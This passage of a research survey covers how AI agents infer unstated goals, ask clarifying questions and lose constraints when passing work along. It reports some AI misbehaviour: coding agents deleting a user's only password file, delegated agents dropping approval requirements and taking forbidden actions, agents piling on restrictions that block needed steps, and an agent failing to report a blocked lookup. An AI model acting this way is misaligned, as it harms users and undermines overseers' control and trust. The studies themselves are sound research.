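| Object | Literal listener's belief | Chance that a speaker who means it says "blue" | Pragmatic listener's belief |
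|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which is unambiguous. That word is twice as useful as "blue" for this purpose, so the speaker would be twice as likely to choose it. A speaker who meant the blue square had no unambiguous word, because "square" is as ambiguous as "blue". A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore thinks the blue square is more likely. A strong enough prior can reverse this. If the listener already thought the circle was three times as likely as the blue square, the circle would still have a probability of 0.67 after the listener heard "blue".

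The same reasoning applies to the parts order. If the buyer's agent had wanted the plane, it could have asked for air freight by name instead of using the less direct "as soon as possible". It therefore more likely meant the truck, provided it knew that a plane was available.

Standard versions of the model cannot handle exaggeration or irony. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that the pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any reading that conflicts with the literal meaning. If the buyer's agent writes, "We needed these yesterday," the listener can only conclude that the deadline has passed. *(RSA)^2* deals with this by having the listener also infer which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using.

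The model of the speaker also depends on an assumption about the listener. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that the listener has to make the matching inference to fill in what the speaker leaves unsaid, and keep doing so as circumstances change. The evidence that listeners do this comes from conversations between people. Researchers testing speakers that plan several messages ahead have used simulated listeners, which don't account for the possibility that the speaker forgot something.

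### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An agent can reason about actions in the same way as words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability of a goal g after an action a:

P(g | a) ∝ P(g) · P(a | g)

P(g) is the prior probability of the goal. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability that a sensible agent with that goal would take the action. To estimate the likelihood, a program usually works out how the other agent could reach the goal and assumes that the agent is more likely to take more efficient routes, while allowing for mistakes.

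Suppose the supplier's agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that the buyer wants air freight and 0.7 that the truck will do. The buyer's agent then says that the production line stops on Friday. A buyer who needs air freight would mention this with a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a buyer who is happy with the truck.

| Reading | Prior | Probability of the remark | Product | Posterior |
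|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air freight | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Truck | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The posterior is the updated probability, found by dividing each product by their sum, 0.38. One remark has made air freight the likelier reading.

The supplier's agent must still choose between the plane and the truck, and the choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an unnecessary flight would waste $3,000 of the buyer's money and a late delivery would cost the buyer $5,000. Before the remark, the expected loss was $2,100 for the plane and $1,500 for the truck, so the truck was the better choice. After the remark, the expected loss is about $1,100 for the plane and $3,200 for the truck, so the plane is better. If an unnecessary flight wasted $10,000 instead, the truck would still be the better choice, even with a 0.63 probability that the order is urgent.

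### Assistance games

In the calculation above, the buyer's agent acts as if nobody were trying to infer what it wants. But a person who knows that a machine is learning from them may act differently to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their two actions and a value θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns about it from the person's actions.

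The robot shares the person's reward, which is different from copying the person's desires. A robot that sees that someone wants coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

One of their examples shows why it can be better for a person to teach a robot than to simply do the task well. The person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If the person were working alone, the best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that infers a strong preference from this will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the person hardly cares which it makes, and it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own items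 by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by about 4. Older methods assume that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, so they don't allow for this choice.

The person also has no reason to mislead the robot, because a worse guess about θ is bad for both of them. This describes the buyer's agent and its production manager, or the agent and its own company's warehouse, fairly well, but not the buyer and the outside supplier, who want different prices.

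Solving these games exactly is very hard, and for years researchers studied them only in small settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10^400 goals. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan while it is unsure what the person is building. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

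### An assistant that reads instructions and actions together

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines most of these ideas in a system called CLIPS. The system assumes that the person plans for both parties, carries out their own half, and mentions a few important steps of the other half aloud. For every possible goal, CLIPS works out such a joint plan, checks how well it predicts the person's actions, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words would be under that plan. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into a probability for each goal, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

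CLIPS does not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person. If it did, an assistant that had stood still so far could conclude that the person must have a goal that requires no help.

In one household scene, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant must infer that it should bring three of each. Other tests used a grid puzzle in which players need coloured keys to reach one of four gems. When a person asks for a red key but the route to the likely gem has two red doors, CLIPS fetches two keys. Tan and colleagues compared CLIPS with 100 people and several simpler methods on 30 of these puzzles.

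| Method | Average probability given to the true goal | Share of the best helping actions chosen | Length of resulting plan (CLIPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 85% | – |
| Inference from the instruction only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Inference from actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction-following | – | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V, a language model that reads images | 0.29 | 37% | – |

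No method could reach a probability of 1 because some puzzles do not contain enough information to determine the goal. The pattern was similar in the household scenes, where CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Words and actions are worth combining because each rules out goals that the other leaves open.

The comparison with GPT-4V is less informative today because the model is old. GPT-4V also saw only the last frame of each scene, while CLIPS had an exact description of the puzzle's rules and a complete list of possible goals. Nobody can write such a list for a company that buys parts, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal becomes impractical as the list grows.

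### Do agents act on what they infer?

Language models can often describe what another party wants without being given a list of goals, but they may not act on that knowledge. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They found that many open models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even when the partner followed a very simple pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that a model may correctly state that two players should take turns and then fail to do so.

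An agent can correctly identify what its partner is doing and still choose a task that doesn't fit with it. In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and lose time if both wash dishes while nobody cooks. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tested ProAgent, an existing language-model agent, with unfamiliar partners in this game. In an open kitchen, ProAgent identified the partner's current task correctly 78% of the time. In 41% of the decisions where its estimate was right, it still started or continued a task that did not fit with the partner's.

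Goel and colleagues' agent estimates the partner's task with Bayes' rule, and interrupts itself to replan when the partner does something improbable under a confident, stable estimate. Its estimates were hardly better, at 79%, but the rate of ill-fitting choices fell to 20%. With partners who preferred plating and washing, the average score rose from 732 to 1,533. Agents that replanned on a fixed schedule or after every notable event scored about as well in that setting, but made between 43 and 169 new plans per game instead of two. The improvement was small in a kitchen where the players must depend closely on each other, and all the language-model agents scored near zero there. Agents trained specifically for the game still beat the language-model agents in most settings.

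*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on household tasks in which agents have private information and can send few messages. For example, one agent might have to open a fridge and make sure that another agent, in a different room, knows it is open. After each run, the agents also answered questions about what their partners knew. On the hard tasks, the models averaged 45% on these questions, but no model succeeded in all three attempts at any task. The table gives average success for four of the models.

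| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: questions answered correctly | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini-Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report beliefs without being able to use them. Results on the hard set support this, but on the standard set the two Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered questions correctly. How the tasks were built probably explains part of the difference between the two sets. An automated generator wrote the hard set mostly from examples that leading models had failed to complete, which lowers completion rates without making the questions harder.

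Juneja and colleagues checked 40 of the failures by hand and traced 37 to problems with who knew what. In eight cases, an agent did the physical job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it found out. In seven, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after a partner had acted on a wrong guess.

Some recent models do much better on a simpler test. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and the same four words, and asked them to choose the same one without communicating. For a nurse and a pilot, the words might be "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "uniform" is the natural choice. If only the nurse knows the other's profession, both should choose "cockpit", because the pilot has no reason to choose anything else.

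Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected nearly every time in both situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, did so only 20% to 30% of the time, usually because the better-informed player failed to account for how little its partner knew. When neither player knew the other's profession and the neutral word was the best choice, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have helped it.

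The evidence with human partners is limited but points the same way. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people working with a robot needed 5.2 steps on average when its planner explicitly inferred their goal and 6.4 when it did not.

### When several goals fit the evidence

An agent often can't infer a single goal from another agent's behaviour, because many goals would produce the same behaviour. For example, a buyer's production line might be stopping on Friday for lack of parts or for planned maintenance. If the stop is for maintenance, the buyer has ten days' stock and doesn't need parts sent by air.

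In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested how well models infer a person's unstated goals. They gave each model some of the person's goals and a plan the person expected an agent to follow, then asked for the full set of goals. This is difficult because a finished plan makes many things true, and the person cares about only some of them. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It identified the full set exactly in only 12% to 52% of cases, and up to a quarter of its answers included goals the person did not have. None of the models asked a question without being told to.

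An agent can reduce the ambiguity by changing the situation and watching how the other agent responds. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that an agent can learn a shared reward efficiently when its choices strongly affect what happens next. For example, the supplier's agent could quote for both the truck and the plane and see which quote the buyer's agent accepts.

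An agent also doesn't always need to know the goal before it helps. In one of the CLIPS puzzles, a person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both of the gems the person probably wants. Similarly, the supplier's agent can pack the 400 parts right away, since they need packing whichever way they travel.

### When the starting assumptions are wrong

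A confident but wrong prior is more dangerous than an uncertain one, because the agent won't see any reason to check. Suppose the supplier's past customers were nearly always content with the truck, so its agent starts with a probability of 0.05 that this customer wants air freight. The remark about Friday raises that to only 0.17, and it would take three separate remarks of the same strength to bring it above 0.5. If the agent had started at zero, no amount of evidence would raise the probability.

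The usual remedy is to watch for surprises. Goel and colleagues' agent checks each new action against its existing estimate before updating, so it notices when its assumptions have failed. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes a related design that switches between a few fixed beliefs depending on how surprising events are. These checks work only if evidence keeps arriving. If a supplier's agent books a truck after a single message, it may not learn of a mistake until someone complains.

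The agent can also be wrong about how its partner reasons. The supplier's agent might treat the missing words "by air" as a deliberate hint when the buyer's agent never knew there was a plane. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, when both sides want the same thing, a robot that takes actions at face value does better with a person who is trying to teach than a robot that looks for lessons does with a person who isn't trying to teach. An agent that doesn't know its partner should therefore be slow to look for hints, though it can adjust later. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) finds that language-model agents coordinate badly when they reason about each other's reasoning to different depths, and describes an agent that estimates its partner's depth from the partner's moves.

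### When the partner is not sincere

Everything so far assumes that the other side's words and actions reflect what it wants. A buyer's agent that has learned that the supplier prioritizes customers in trouble may report a stoppage whether or not there is one. If the supplier's agent doesn't allow for this, it will prioritize whichever customer complains most.

Bayes' rule can take insincerity into account. If the remark has a probability of 0.8 under both readings, the posterior for air freight stays at 0.3, and the supplier's agent has learned nothing from the remark. Scontras and colleagues describe versions of the speech act model in which the listener also considers whether the speaker has motives other than informing, such as politeness. Evidence that costs something to produce is more reliable than talk. A buyer with ten days' stock would rarely agree to pay the full price of the plane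 just to keep up a pretence.

This defence has limits. The supplier's agent must estimate the buyer's honesty as well as its needs, and may have very little evidence about either. An honest buyer also has a reason to say less, because an agent that correctly infers an urgent need can use it to charge more. Estimating what a bargaining opponent wants is a harder problem and has its own methods.

### Gaps the principal wanted left alone

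An agent that is good at filling in missing details may supply some that its principal left out on purpose. To help the supplier's agent choose, the buyer's agent might explain that only one day's stock remains, which the production manager had kept quiet to avoid a rush fee. Juneja and colleagues saw something similar in tasks where each agent had a private aim alongside the shared one. Some agents announced their private aims immediately, which let the others block them.

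A coding agent that misjudges a request can delete files the user needs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the password file. In matched tests of Claude Code, the rate of such unauthorised actions was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch, and 17.1% without that passage.

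Ideally, an agent should infer unstated limits as well as unstated wishes. A supporter of inference can therefore argue that these agents inferred too little rather than too much. Anyone who had understood the request would have left the passwords alone, just as Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's user expected the assistant to leave alone files without a backup. But the 0.0% is a strong argument for writing down the most important limits and leaving only the rest to inference.

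The software around a model also affects how often it takes unauthorised actions. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, took such actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three products that continue by default took them in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product.

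## Asking, confirming and correcting

The supplier's agent could skip most of this guesswork by asking, "Will Thursday's truck do, or do you need the parts tomorrow?" The buyer's side already knows the answer, so a short reply would settle more than a long chain of inference. People who favour asking think both sides build understanding together over several turns, so an agent that receives an unclear request should ask a quick question, repeat back what it is about to do, and correct any mistakes that still get through. Neither side then has to define every phrase in advance or start with the right assumptions about an unfamiliar partner.

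### How people check that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people in conversation establish that they have understood what one of them said, which makes it part of their common ground. This process, called grounding, has a presentation phase, in which one person says something for the other to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it.

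In one recorded exchange, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara says, "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not managed to ask his question until he said "yeah", although he had already said all the words. A listener may fail to notice that someone spoke, notice but mishear, hear correctly but miss the meaning, or understand. A protocol's confirmation that a message arrived and parsed correctly corresponds roughly to hearing the words.

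People also look for positive evidence that they were understood, rather than assuming it when nobody complains. The evidence may be an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next remark that makes sense only if the listener understood. "I've booked 400 parts on Thursday's truck" is much stronger evidence than "Confirmed: 400 parts, as soon as possible", which the supplier's agent could send under either reading.

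A read-back is a more deliberate check. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, one person gives a book number, "F six two", the other repeats it, and the first says "yes". Repeating the exact words works for a number, where the main risk is mishearing, but the receiver has to put an ambiguous phrase into different words, since repeating it would be just as ambiguous.

If every acceptance needed its own acceptance, a conversation would never end. Clark and Brennan argue that people stop confirming once they have understood each other well enough "for current purposes". An order for 400 parts therefore needs more checking than a question about opening hours. People also try to minimise their combined work, so a speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it. By this standard, "as soon as possible" can be a good opening message if the other agent asks what it means.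 The balance may differ for language models, which can easily write a longer first message but need another full run for each extra turn.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of the question. The gain is the difference between what the agent could expect to achieve if it knew the goal and what it can expect to achieve now:

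Value of asking = Σ P(g) · maxₐ U(a, g) − maxₐ Σ P(g) · U(a, g)

P(g) is the probability of goal g, and U(a, g) is the value of action a if g is the goal. In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each goal. In the second, it has to pick one action without knowing which goal is right.

After the remark about Friday, the supplier's agent puts a probability of 0.63 on air freight. A needless flight would waste $3,000 and a late delivery would cost $5,000. If a correct choice scores 100 and a late truck scores 0, a needless flight scores 40.

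| Choice | Value if the buyer wants air freight | Value if the truck will do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the plane | 100 | 40 | 77.9 |
| Book the truck | 0 | 100 | 36.8 |
| Learn the answer, then book | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(The expected values use the unrounded probability, 0.632.) The question is worth up to 22.1 points, or about $1,100, but less if the answer might be vague or wrong.

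Before the remark, when the probability of air freight was 0.3, the truck had an expected value of 70 points and a question was worth up to 30. A question is worth the most, 37.5 points, when the probability is 0.375 and the plane and truck look equally good. Its value falls to 3 points when the probability reaches 0.95. The overconfident agent that started with a probability of 0.05 would think a question was worth only 5 points.

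The calculation assumes that the answer arrives in time. Suppose the only plane leaves tonight, and the supplier's agent holds the parts until it hears back. If the reply comes too late, only the truck is left, with an expected value of 36.8. Waiting beats booking the plane immediately only if the chance of a timely reply is above 65%. A better plan is to ask now and book the plane just before the cut-off if nobody has answered.

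### Do agents notice that something is missing?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for information when their instructions are unclear. It used six versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models were tested on these versions and on the complete instructions in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents asked for information in 26.6% of the runs with unclear instructions in one harness, NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

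Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer from how well the same model and harness did with complete instructions. Success in the table means finishing the task without breaking any constraint, including constraints the agent never saw.

| Missing information | Tasks completed | Success | Estimated success if somebody answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
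| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is the most serious problem for the view that agents should just ask. An agent without a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, but an agent that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the job without any sign of trouble. For example, the supplier's agent can book the plane and mark the order complete without considering whether the buyer had a freight limit.

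*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can, to some extent, identify ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer them. They ask even less often with retrieved background documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, reports that agents also tend to invent missing details that a tool needs rather than ask for them.

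Telling agents to ask more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies for handling ambiguous questions in conversations with a simulated user. On two sets of questions, a clarification strategy reduced incorrect assumptions by more than 60%, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8% on one set and from 66.2% to 61.7% on the other. The models also asked many more repeated and irrelevant questions. In paired coding, failed attempts also tend to involve more questions.

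### Questions between agents

Questions between agents help most when one agent has a lot of information and doesn't know which part the other needs. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knew an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. The agents could send only 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Two Qwen models each got 74 of 100 cases right when the agent with the manual had to send what it could without knowing the code, and all 100 when the other agent sent the code first.

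Asking first reduces communication because the whole manual doesn't have to be sent. With 64 entries, a question needs six bits to identify one, and a yes-or-no answer needs one more. Answering without knowing the question takes on the order of 64 bits. Asking gave no advantage when Chu and Shen compressed the entries until they all fit in one message. The benefit also depends on the model asking. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better with the question-first method than without it.

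Agents can also learn more by asking each other for facts than for judgments. Suppose one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which of two connectors arrived. If each reports only the probability that they match, both will say 50% and learn nothing, whereas exchanging the connector types would give them the answer. In 60 cases involving product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave the correct answer in all 60. Similarly, "How many days' stock do you have?" is more useful than "How urgent is this?" because the supplier's agent can compare the answer with the truck schedule.

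*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) gave two agents different clues to the same puzzle. In the strongest set-up, they succeeded most often when both could offer and request information. Some silent agents also did well, but they broke the rules more often, and people who worked with silent agents found them more confusing.

### Teaching agents when to ask

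A developer can also give the job of asking to a separate model. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, examined 824 logs of agents working together and sorted the errors in their handovers by type. Distorted results made up 36.8%, missing details 29.1%, and confusion over what a name or pronoun referred to 27.3%. In the other 6.8%, an agent received work it wasn't suited for. They then trained a small model to read each message between agents and decide whether to ask a question, whom to ask and how to phrase it.

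The small model first learned to imitate a stronger model's questions. Further training rewarded it for asking questions that resolved the problem and for getting the final answer right, and penalised it for asking questions that left more to clarify or for interrupting repeatedly. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, the small model raised the average scores of four multi-agent systems by 3.3 to 3.5 points. GPT-5 in the same role raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points. On one mathematics test, the small model added 8% to the running time and 5% to the cost, compared with 29% and 34% for GPT-5.

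Without the penalty for repeated questions, accuracy on a programming test fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, so asking less improved the result. A single question resolved 82.5% of the missing details but only 58.3% of the confused references. The gains are encouraging, but Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the working agents, and part of the improvement may come from having another model read every message.

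Two newer training methods are closer to the calculation above because they reward agents for the information their questions recover. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests but not for staying quiet when a request is clear. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to ask when the answer should help them use their tools correctly.

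### What gets lost when agents pass work on

The agent that acts often never sees the original request. A production manager might tell a planning agent, "We're getting a bit low on these, but don't pay for air freight." The planning agent tells a purchasing agent to "get 400 parts quickly on the normal budget", and the purchasing agent asks the supplier for 400 parts "as soon as possible". Each message is reasonable, but neither the purchasing agent nor the supplier has been told to avoid air freight.

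A simple model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that each handover loses the same share of the remaining intent. If that share is 3%, five handovers lose 14.1% of the original intent and ten lose 26.3%. Experiments suggest that most of the loss instead happens the first time an agent restates the task.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on a brief with 12 facts six times, in five formats. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format, while a much weaker one kept 61% to 82%. Most of the strong model's loss came when it first put the brief into the format. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 600 office tasks where the user reserved certain steps for approval, such as sending a payment. More than 70% of the lost constraints disappeared at the first handover, even in hierarchies with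 three levels of supervisors.

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested agents that checked bank customers for signs of financial crime. In the hardest cases, a fact had to cross two handovers to reach the agent that needed it. The table shows the share of discovered facts that were lost on the way.

| How the agents divided the work | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent did everything | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
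| Each agent passed its work to the next | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| A lead agent delegated to specialists | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros are true by design, since it has nobody to hand facts over to. The samples are small, but losing a warning sign made the system fail to report a risky customer, and losing a fact that cleared a customer made it report an innocent one. With Qwen, the lead agent and its specialists also found relevant facts more often than the single agent did, but then lost most of them.

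Xu and colleagues found that better models don't always solve the problem. Teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's constraint 44.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for teams led by the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. Another language model judged whether the constraint was lost. Sol rarely took a forbidden action itself, but the Nano agents it led often did.

A constraint can also stay in the text while losing its force. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer reports that nobody has approved sharing a document outside the company. The handover describes the approval as a formality, so the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but asks to send the document anyway. In the study's tests, 97.2% of the constraints lost their force after repeated summarising. Sun and colleagues deliberately created this and other conditions that encourage such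 changes, so their rates don't measure how often constraints weaken in ordinary work.

Some of what an agent learns is hard to write down. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared one agent that kept its memory through repeated attempts at a task with a chain of agents that each took over from the last. The chain lost 19% of the improvement that memory provided when the agents ran on gpt-6-astra, and 48% when they ran on gpt-5.6-luna. After eight agents, a chain typically did about as well as the single agent did after four attempts.

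### Keeping the original requirement

One remedy is to give the important parts of a constraint their own fields. Sun and colleagues added four such fields to damaged handovers: the order to stop, what must happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. When they ran the next agent again, it recognised the constraint in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation worked nearly as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it left the faulty handover in place for any other agent that might rely on it.

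The benefit of structure is less clear when a model has to fill in the fields itself. In Zeng's test, the strong model preserved all 12 facts when it was simply told to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and its messages were shorter than those in JSON, a structured format. The weak model lost 20% of the facts while converting the brief to JSON, though JSON protected the remaining facts well after that. Structure also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one partway along the chain, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of cases.

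*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter method. A lead agent copied every requirement word for word from the user's request and wrote a rule for each, and ordinary software then checked the final decision against these rules. With no attacker present, this was no better than plain JSON for two of the models tested. Decisions that broke a requirement got through in 11.1% of runs with the stricter method and 2.8% with JSON for one model, and in 16.7% and 8.3% for the other, though the paper did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. With a third model, replacing the lead agent's list with a perfect one eliminated the remaining violations, so the checking worked but the lead agent had misread or missed some of the requirements.

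Checking actions against the user's original request avoids relying on every agent in the chain. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the user's limits. In one, a separate component read the original request, drew up a policy, and checked every action against it. This reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models and blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary steps. In the other, the agents passed the policy down the chain, and each could tighten it but not loosen it. This stopped all unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary steps, because agents kept adding restrictions.

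This works well inside one company. A buyer would be much less willing to let the supplier's agent read the manager's original message, which might include the buyer's maximum price.

### Reading back and repairing mistakes

If most losses happen at the first restatement, that is the best place for a read-back. The planning agent could tell the production manager, "I'll order 400 parts for delivery within ten days, by the cheapest route," and the manager could correct any mistake. The read-back should include the consequences of the order, such as the date and the freight charge. Otherwise, the manager might quickly approve "400 parts, expedited" without realizing that it means air freight, which they would have refused to pay for.

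Few studies seem to have directly tested read-backs between language-model agents. The closest example is *GenCoord* (2026), in which two agents discuss a plan in ordinary language, and then one submits a list of who will do what. The other must accept that exact list, or submit a matching one, before the plan counts as agreed. This makes it clear what they agreed to, although an agent can still accept a list it has misunderstood. *Drift-Bench* (2026) lets agents ask for a yes or no before a risky action, but a simulated user answers.

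Agents seem able to recover from some failures. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited supply of resources for their own private projects. The agents could exchange messages before each round, but if together they asked for more than the supply, both got nothing. Even when their goals were fully compatible, talking raised their joint reward from 57% to 87% of the maximum. After a failed round, they earned something in the next one 83% of the time.

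The agents were worse at improving a plan that merely worked. Each model could find the best allocation alone, but pairs often lost track of what they had agreed or stuck to an early proposal. Shared history can preserve poor plans as well as good ones. When Qwen 3.5 Flash agents had compatible goals and settled on a poor but workable allocation, they repeated it 61% of the time with the same partner. That fell to 21% when one agent's memory was wiped between rounds, though the lower figure comes from just 24 cases.

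Repair also depends on someone reporting the problem. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that was sent to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The agent didn't report this to the agent that had sent it, which repeated the request and ran into the same obstacle. Reporting a mistake may not be enough either. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that every model it tested was unreliable in its own way when a conversation with a user required corrections. A correction can also come too late, such as after a plane has left.

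### Whom to ask

The supplier's agent can ask only the buyer's agent, which may not have the answer. If it doesn't, it should go back to the production manager rather than make something up, because only the manager can say what the buyer would accept. The truck's departure time has to come from the supplier's agent.

The manager wants the buyer's agent to understand the order, so has little reason to mislead it, but may take hours to reply and may not want constant interruptions. If interrupting the manager is equivalent to losing 25 points, a question that gains 22.1 isn't worth asking. The supplier's agent can answer in seconds, but its answer may serve the supplier's interests.

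A question can also be part of the bargaining. If the supplier's agent asks "When will you run out?", an honest answer helps it choose between truck and plane, but also helps it work out how much it could charge. The buyer's agent also reveals information when it asks questions. "Is there anything before Thursday?" suggests that Thursday may be too late.

The supplier's agent could avoid asking about stock by offering delivery by truck at the normal rate or by plane for $3,000 more. The buyer's agent can then choose without explaining why. Its choice still reveals something about how much the buyer values speed, and a supplier that expects only desperate customers to choose the plane can charge more for it.

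## Designing the rules of bargaining

Two agents can understand each other perfectly and still want different prices. Supporters of bargaining rules therefore assume that each agent will pursue its own principal's interests. They look for rules under which such agents still reach good deals.

In *Consenting Agents*, a 1993 lecture on the ideas in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine engineers from rival computer companies meeting to agree on a standard. No company can program another's agents, but the companies can decide together how the agents will make deals. That decision affects which strategies are worth programming.

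In one of their examples, a telephone collects bids from three carriers and gives the call to the lowest bidder. One carrier could profitably take the call for 18 cents a minute, and the others bid 20 and 23. If the winner is paid its own bid, the cheapest carrier has a reason to bid just below what it guesses its rivals will bid. If it guesses too high and bids 21 cents, it loses the call to a carrier with higher costs. Under a second-price rule, the lowest bidder still wins but is paid the second-lowest bid, so a carrier that bids 18 cents gets 20. Bidding higher could only lose it a profitable call, and bidding lower could only win it an unprofitable one, so it does best to bid honestly.

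A buyer with several possible suppliers could use the same rule. With only one supplier, there is no second bid to set the price, so the two agents have to bargain.

### Reservation values and disagreement points

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $10,000 for the 400 parts and the supplier would accept as little as $8,000. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Both would accept any price in between. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) call this range the zone of possible agreement in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They note that neither side knows whether the zone exists, because each knows only its own limit.

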